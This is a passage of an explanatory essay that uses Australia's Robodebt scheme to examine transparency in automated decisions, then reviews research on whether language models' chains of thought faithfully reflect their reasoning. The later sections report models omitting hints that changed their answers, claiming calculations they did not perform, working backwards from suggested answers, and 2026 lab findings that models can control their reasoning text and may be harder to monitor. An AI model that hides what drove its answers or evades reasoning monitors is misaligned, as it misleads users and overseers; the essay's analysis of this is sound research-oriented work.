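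The first letter told recipients to go online and check the employer's figure. The woman in our example would have seen A$26,000 for the financial year, recognised it as correct and confirmed it. The commission found that people who did this got no warning that the department would average the figure. Confirming a correct figure could therefore produce a debt the person did not owe, and the debt notice contained no explanation.

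Staff had left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Many people never saw a letter, because the department used old addresses for former recipients. Some first heard of their debt from a debt collector. Only about 40% of people had made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department had reason to expect that it would average the income of most of the others. By 27 January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those subject to the new online system.

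Recipients could correct the employer's figure, but this reversed the burden of proof. Whereas the department had previously looked for evidence of a debt, recipients now had to prove there was none, for periods up to five years earlier. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Missing payslips could be hard to replace because some employers had gone out of business and some recipients were embarrassed to tell a former employer that they had been on benefits.

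An explanation would have removed part of this burden. If the woman had known that the debt depended on when her job ended, she could have looked for a single document showing that date instead of a year of payslips. An explanation would not have helped someone who had worked irregular hours for a company that no longer existed.

Information also failed to get through within the government. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 noted that the plan would need new legislation. A few weeks later, officials prepared a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging. It stated that no legislation was needed and, falsely, that the way of assessing income would stay the same.

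In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked for the earlier legal advice. Officials gave it to him but falsely said they had changed the process to address the lawyers' concerns. He left the question of legality out of his report, and ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. In August 2018 an outside law firm wrote in a draft opinion that the law did not permit this use of averaging. The draft was never finalised or acted on.

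Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace a department's decision with its own. But they first had to understand what had happened, which the commission thought was virtually impossible from the department's documents. Carney calculates that only about one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal.

The tribunal ruled against Robodebt in about 210 cases. The department complied with each ruling but kept averaging other people's income. It never appealed, which would have led to a public hearing and a published decision. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so people with the same problem could not read how others had won.

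### Refunds and compensation

Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling on averaging. In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without evidence of steady earnings over the exact period in question. The government settled the second case in November, and the court declared that averaged tax office data could not establish a debt. The minister announced that month that the department would stop raising debts from averaged data alone.

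According to the commission, the government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judgment that approved the latest compensation, Beach (2026) gives a similar total of at least A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people, or about A$4,100 each on average. Carney counts more people, 526,000, with 794,000 debts between them.

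Recipients had also brought a class action, which they settled for about A$112 million in compensation on top of the refunds. The court approved the settlement in 2021. The royal commission then made thousands of documents public, many of which the recipients' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported the more serious claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government agreed to pay up to A$475 million more, and Beach approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026.

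Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people registered for a share of the settlement. Most people who repaid some of an unlawful debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without further proof. Those who repaid nothing can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. Anyone eligible for these payments can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may lead to a larger payment, including up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. The administrators expect to finish the fixed payments by February 2027 and the rest by the end of July 2028.

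One recipient objected that people in severe hardship at the time were the least able to obtain or keep evidence of the harm. Beach thought it reasonable to ask for some proof from people whose losses were not obvious, but their compensation again depends on records from years ago.

### Secrecy or illegality

Explaining how Robodebt calculated its debts would not have made them lawful. The government lawyers who objected in 2014 understood averaging, and the scheme went ahead anyway. By January 2017 the media had run many stories about wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service had written to the minister explaining how averaging produced them, but the department continued the scheme for almost three more years.

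This is a serious problem for the argument that organisations need explanations to answer for their decisions. From early 2017 the public knew roughly what was wrong, though Carney notes that even the lawyers in the Federal Court cases did not know the finer details. The government lacked a reason to stop, because it could ignore the tribunal and wanted the savings it had promised in its budget.

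Carney had published an article criticising averaging. In 2018 a tribunal member relied on it in ruling that averaging was unlawful. The article and the ruling together led officials to ask for the outside legal opinion, which they then left in draft.

Still, openness would probably have made a difference at several earlier points. If the Cabinet proposal had disclosed averaging, ministers would have had to ask Parliament to change people's entitlements retrospectively. The commission was certain that this would have met parliamentary and public opposition. If the letters had shown the calculation, many people who had worked for only part of a year could have objected before the department raised a debt. Published tribunal decisions would have given later applicants an argument to copy. The 2026 settlement is the clearest evidence that openness matters, because it followed from the release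 of internal documents. But those documents showed what officials knew about the rule, which no explanation of the rule would have included.

Robodebt also had faults besides its illegality. If Parliament had authorised averaging, the woman in our example would still have owed A$6,435 because of income she never had. Carney imagines a scheme with all of Robodebt's features except its illegality, and doubts that the old system of review would have ended it without a change of government. Its victims could not have challenged their debts as unlawful, so they would have had even more need to see how the debts were calculated.

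Robodebt shows that a readable rule does not make a decision transparent. Because the department kept the rule secret, Robodebt was a black box in Rudin's sense. The rule was simple enough to explain easily, but its simplicity gave the department no reason to do so. Besides the rule, recipients needed to see the figures and dates the department had used and the legal basis for the debt. Explaining the debt would have revealed that the department had used an average, and to justify it, the department would have had to address a law that required actual income.

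### Reforms up to 2026

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated services that would give people a clear way to seek review. Departments would explain on their websites, in plain language, how each automated process works, and would let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also proposed a body to audit automated decisions, and asked for important first-level tribunal rulings on social security to be published.

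The government has made most progress on the tribunal. Its replacement, the Administrative Review Tribunal, can publish anonymised reasons for key rulings, and its president must tell ministers about problems that affect many cases. If the tribunal refers such a problem to a department, the department has three months to report its response. Carney sees this as a considerable advance, but points out that a tribunal can't be relied on to find widespread errors if hardly anyone reaches it. The government refused to end the automatic secrecy of Cabinet documents, so a future scheme's crucial details could stay hidden in the same way.

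The legal framework has moved more slowly. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ended in January 2025. In July 2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to develop a framework for federal agencies, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported. On 7 September independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill. It would implement the recommendations on the framework and the audit body, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026).

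A narrower duty takes effect on 10 December 2026. Under changes to the Privacy Act, organisations must disclose in their privacy policies that they use computer programs and personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect people. Carney notes that they need not reveal how the programs work, so the duty requires much less than European law does. Someone with a Robodebt could learn from such a policy that a computer had been involved, but not that it had divided her pay by 26. The website explanations that the commission recommended would describe only the general process. To find the mistake in her own debt, she would also need a letter showing the A$26,000, the dates and the calculation.

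## Language models that write out their reasoning

The department never wrote the one sentence in a letter that would have told Robodebt's recipients it had averaged their income. Language models readily write explanations of this kind. When asked whether a patient needs a scan, a current model can write several pages of symptoms, rival diagnoses and corrections to its own earlier steps before it answers. Researchers call this text a chain of thought.

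People first got chains of thought by telling models to think step by step, which made the answers more accurate. Companies now train models to write them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to teach the company's models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Models produce this text because it improves their answers, and it may or may not explain those answers.

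A chain of thought looks like the transparency people asked for. Anyone can read it, and a user who expected a different answer can ask why the model didn't give that one, which is the kind of conversation Miller found people want. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning also diagnosed more cases correctly. Unlike a post hoc explanation, a chain of thought comes before the answer. Each word a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the reasoning can help produce the answer. But a model also performs billions of calculations for every word, and these could determine the answer without the text showing it.

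Suppose a model writes that a patient probably has a blood clot because her calf is swollen and she has just taken a long flight. Its explanation is faithful if the swelling and the flight led it to that answer, and justified if they are good reasons to suspect a clot.

### Hints that models leave out

Most researchers who study whether chains of thought are faithful introduce a known influence on the model's answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then repeat the question with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

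Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In some of their experiments, (A) was the correct answer to every example they showed the model. Models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their written reasoning gave other grounds for it without mentioning the pattern. Companies had not yet begun training models to reason, so the result may not apply to current ones.

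*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a 2025 study in which Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two models that did have this training. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length does not show that the reasoning is complete. Further training by reward raised the rates only modestly before they levelled off.

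Young then ran a similar experiment on 12 models that anyone can download, all released by early 2026. Across five kinds of written hint, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently better. The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

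| What the hint told the model | Share of switches in which the model acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The first two hints resemble information in real files. A referral letter may mention what a consultant suspects, and a welfare record contains earlier decisions. If a model follows one of these but lists other grounds for its answer, a doctor or case worker will mistake the repeated judgment for an independent second opinion.

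The two lowest rates are probably too low, though. A small change to a question can alter a model's answer by chance, in which case the hint had no influence for the model to acknowledge. Young's sixth hint only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, and models switched to it in 186 of 5,976 runs. If about as many chance switches occurred with each written hint, the two rates would rise to about 50% for the earlier-answer hint and about 59% for the professor hint, and would still be the lowest.

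The rates also depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. For the figures above, Young had another language model judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method, which first searched for words suggesting the hint was used, gave a rate of 97.3% for the professor hint. Models apparently almost always mentioned the professor, but in over 40% of cases they presented the answer as based on something else. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found. He attributes this partly to his more explicit hints and broader definition of acknowledgement.

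Users may learn even less than these rates suggest, because many see only the final answer. A rough keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. Young thinks the models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a loan applicant who received only the answer would usually not learn what had influenced it.

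Researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning without using planted hints, which are artificial. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues asked models ordinary questions. Among other signs, they looked for models that answered "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter, and that argued differently each time. Models trained to reason did better than others but were not entirely faithful. In earlier work that Young describes, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. The effect varied a lot from task to task, so a model may depend on its written reasoning for some problems and hardly use it for others.

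### What the laboratories reported in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their models' chains of thought may be becoming less revealing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information than its predecessor's. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. Overall, the model broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, ranks the model among the most capable the company has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

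These results show what a model can do under pressure, but they don't measure how often it misleads a doctor who asks an ordinary question, so they can't replace the hint experiments. They do weaken one reason for trusting chains of thought, which is that a model might be unable to reason well without writing down what it is doing. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

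### Reading a model's internals

Researchers can also examine the calculations inside a model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes tools that match patterns of activity inside a model to concepts and trace how one leads to another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down 5 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from people's explanations but had to develop its own way of doing them.

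That explanation came after the answer, but the tools can also test a chain of thought, which the model writes before it answers. For the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched the internal ones, which included finding the square root of 64. For the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When the researchers suggested an answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from it to find steps that would lead there.

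The researchers also changed a step to test whether it affected the answer. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model internally represented Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced the pattern for Texas with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore used the intermediate step, which the researchers could not have learned from its answer alone.

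By 2026 Anthropic was using such methods to assess new models. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary, describes one of them, the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into features. Researchers then label these features with descriptions such as "security bypass" or "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". According to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, features related to rule-breaking were often active while the model broke rules, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of this.

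Tracing a model's internal calculations can reveal more than the text alone, but it mostly helps developers. A hospital that rents access to a model usually can't see its internals. In 2025 the tracing tools captured only a fraction of the calculations, and a researcher needed several hours to understand how a model processed a prompt of a few dozen words. A medical record can run to thousands. The labels are also a kind of post hoc explanation, so they raise the same doubts about faithfulness.

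Anthropic's sums show how far faithfulness and justification can come apart. Carrying the 1 is a false account of how the model got 95 and a perfectly good reason to believe that 36 + 59 = 95. All four combinations occur:

| | The reasons support the answer | The reasons do not support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The text describes what the model did | The square root of 0.64, found through the square root of 64 | "I chose B before, so the answer is B" |
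| The text does not describe what the model did | 36 + 59, explained by carrying the 1 | Steps towards a cosine, found by working backwards from a suggested answer |

### A proof checked by computer

In mathematics, people can sometimes rely on the reasons a model gives without knowing how it found them. In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about whether a quantum computer can answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer. They showed that it cannot if a certain statement about polynomials is true.

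PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) compares such a polynomial to a dial wired to on-off switches. This is its example with four switches, each worth 0 or 1:

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

A switch's influence is the squared change in the dial's reading when someone flips that switch, averaged over all settings of the others. Flipping x₄ always changes the reading by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes it by 0.2, but only when x₂ is on, so its influence is 0.04 / 2 = 0.02. The conjecture is that every polynomial of this kind that stays between 0 and 1 has a switch whose influence is at least a fixed power of v/d, up to a constant factor. The variance of the reading is v, and d is the largest number of switches that act together in one term. Anyone can check the example by hand, but examples can't prove the conjecture because it covers any number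 of switches.

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Its research system, which used an unreleased Anthropic model, had found the proof on the third day of a run. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it, because the program Lean had certified it and human experts had read and understood it.

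A proof in Lean is a series of steps in a formal language. Each step must follow from definitions, axioms or earlier steps according to fixed rules, and Lean rejects the proof if any step does not. The rules are the same whether the steps came from a mathematician, a language model or a guess. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the conjecture and that the checking program works, but neither task requires any knowledge of the model.

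Human mathematicians had earlier failed to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein posted a proof in 2019 but later retracted it because another mathematician had found an apparently fatal flaw in one lemma, according to Aaronson's update to *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*. Readers could have known exactly how Keller and Klein arrived at their argument and still missed the flaw.

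Even a proof known to be correct still needed an explanation. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) organised the proof around four main steps and accepted a weaker numerical result to make the ideas clearer. They were explaining the mathematics, not the model. This is the best support for the view that people need a justification more than an account of how a machine works, which Górski holds about law.

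### How much high-stakes work allows checking

Some administrative decisions can be checked almost like a proof. A model that assessed welfare debts could list each fortnight's pay, the document that showed it and the legal rule that applied, and an ordinary program could redo the arithmetic. Robodebt's calculation would have failed this check for our imaginary recipient, because no document showed that she had earned A$1,000 in a fortnight when she had no job.

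A new fact can overturn a diagnosis but not a valid proof. Suppose a referral letter calls a patient's chest pain muscular and a model agrees, citing a normal first heart tracing and pain that gets worse when someone presses on the chest. A doctor could confirm both facts and find the conclusion reasonable, but the model might have left out that the patient's father died of a heart attack at 45.

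The doctor would therefore want to know whether the letter had influenced the model's answer. If it had, the model may have selected findings that fit the letter, and she should look for findings that don't. Outside mathematics, people often can't judge how well reasons support an answer without knowing how they were selected, so faithfulness matters even to someone who only wants a justification.

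*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. A doctor who saw "antibiotics prescribed" among the reasons for a warning would have noticed the problem. If the tool had instead given her a fluent paragraph about fever and pulse, she could have confirmed that all of it was true without discovering the fault.

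In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. They had AI agents carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. They were writing about how to measure progress in AI, not about explanations, but the gap matters for explanations too. Developers can easily reward a model for correct answers when a computer can mark them, so models are likely to be most reliable where people can check the answer directly, and less reliable where people have little to go on besides the model's reasons.

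High-stakes work includes some tasks with answers that can be checked and others without. Later tests can confirm many diagnoses, which is how Microsoft could score its diagnostic system. There is no definite answer to check against when deciding whether a frail patient should have an operation or whether a child is safe at home. A person can still check the facts a model cites on these questions, but judging what follows from them requires someone with experience and enough time to look for what is missing. A call screener doesn't have the days that expert reviewers can spend on a research paper.

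### The charge of a double standard

People's explanations of their own behaviour are often unreliable too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned the stockings' position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by inferring a plausible cause, without directly knowing the real one. The models that shifted towards (A) and argued for it on other grounds did much the same thing.

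John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics of AI may therefore be applying a double standard. Much like Górski, they said that people give their beliefs and aims as reasons, not an account of their brains, so it is unfair to demand more detail from a machine. Anthropic makes the related point that even neuroscientists do not know every detail of how their own brains work.

This is a good argument against requiring a bank to describe every calculation in its model. It doesn't excuse unfaithful reasoning, because a model has to disclose much less in the hint experiments. "A professor told me the answer was B" is a reason in everyday terms. We would expect a doctor to say so if a colleague's opinion had decided a diagnosis, and expecting the same of a model applies one standard to both.

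People may fail to meet that standard as often as models do, but hospitals and courts don't rely on people's word alone. Patients get second opinions, defendants appeal, and drug researchers don't tell doctors which patients received the drug. Nisbett and Wilson's findings are an equally good reason to have such checks on people and on AI.

One reason to demand more testing of AI than of people is that AI is much easier to test. A hospital can give a model thousands of records with and without referral letters and count how often the diagnosis changes, but it can't make a doctor forget a letter and judge the same patient afresh. The results also matter more for AI, because one model may repeat the same bias when advising doctors in hundreds of hospitals, while individual doctors' biases differ. This method only finds influences that someone thinks to remove, so a hospital that tested the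 effect of referral letters could still miss the effect of patients' addresses.
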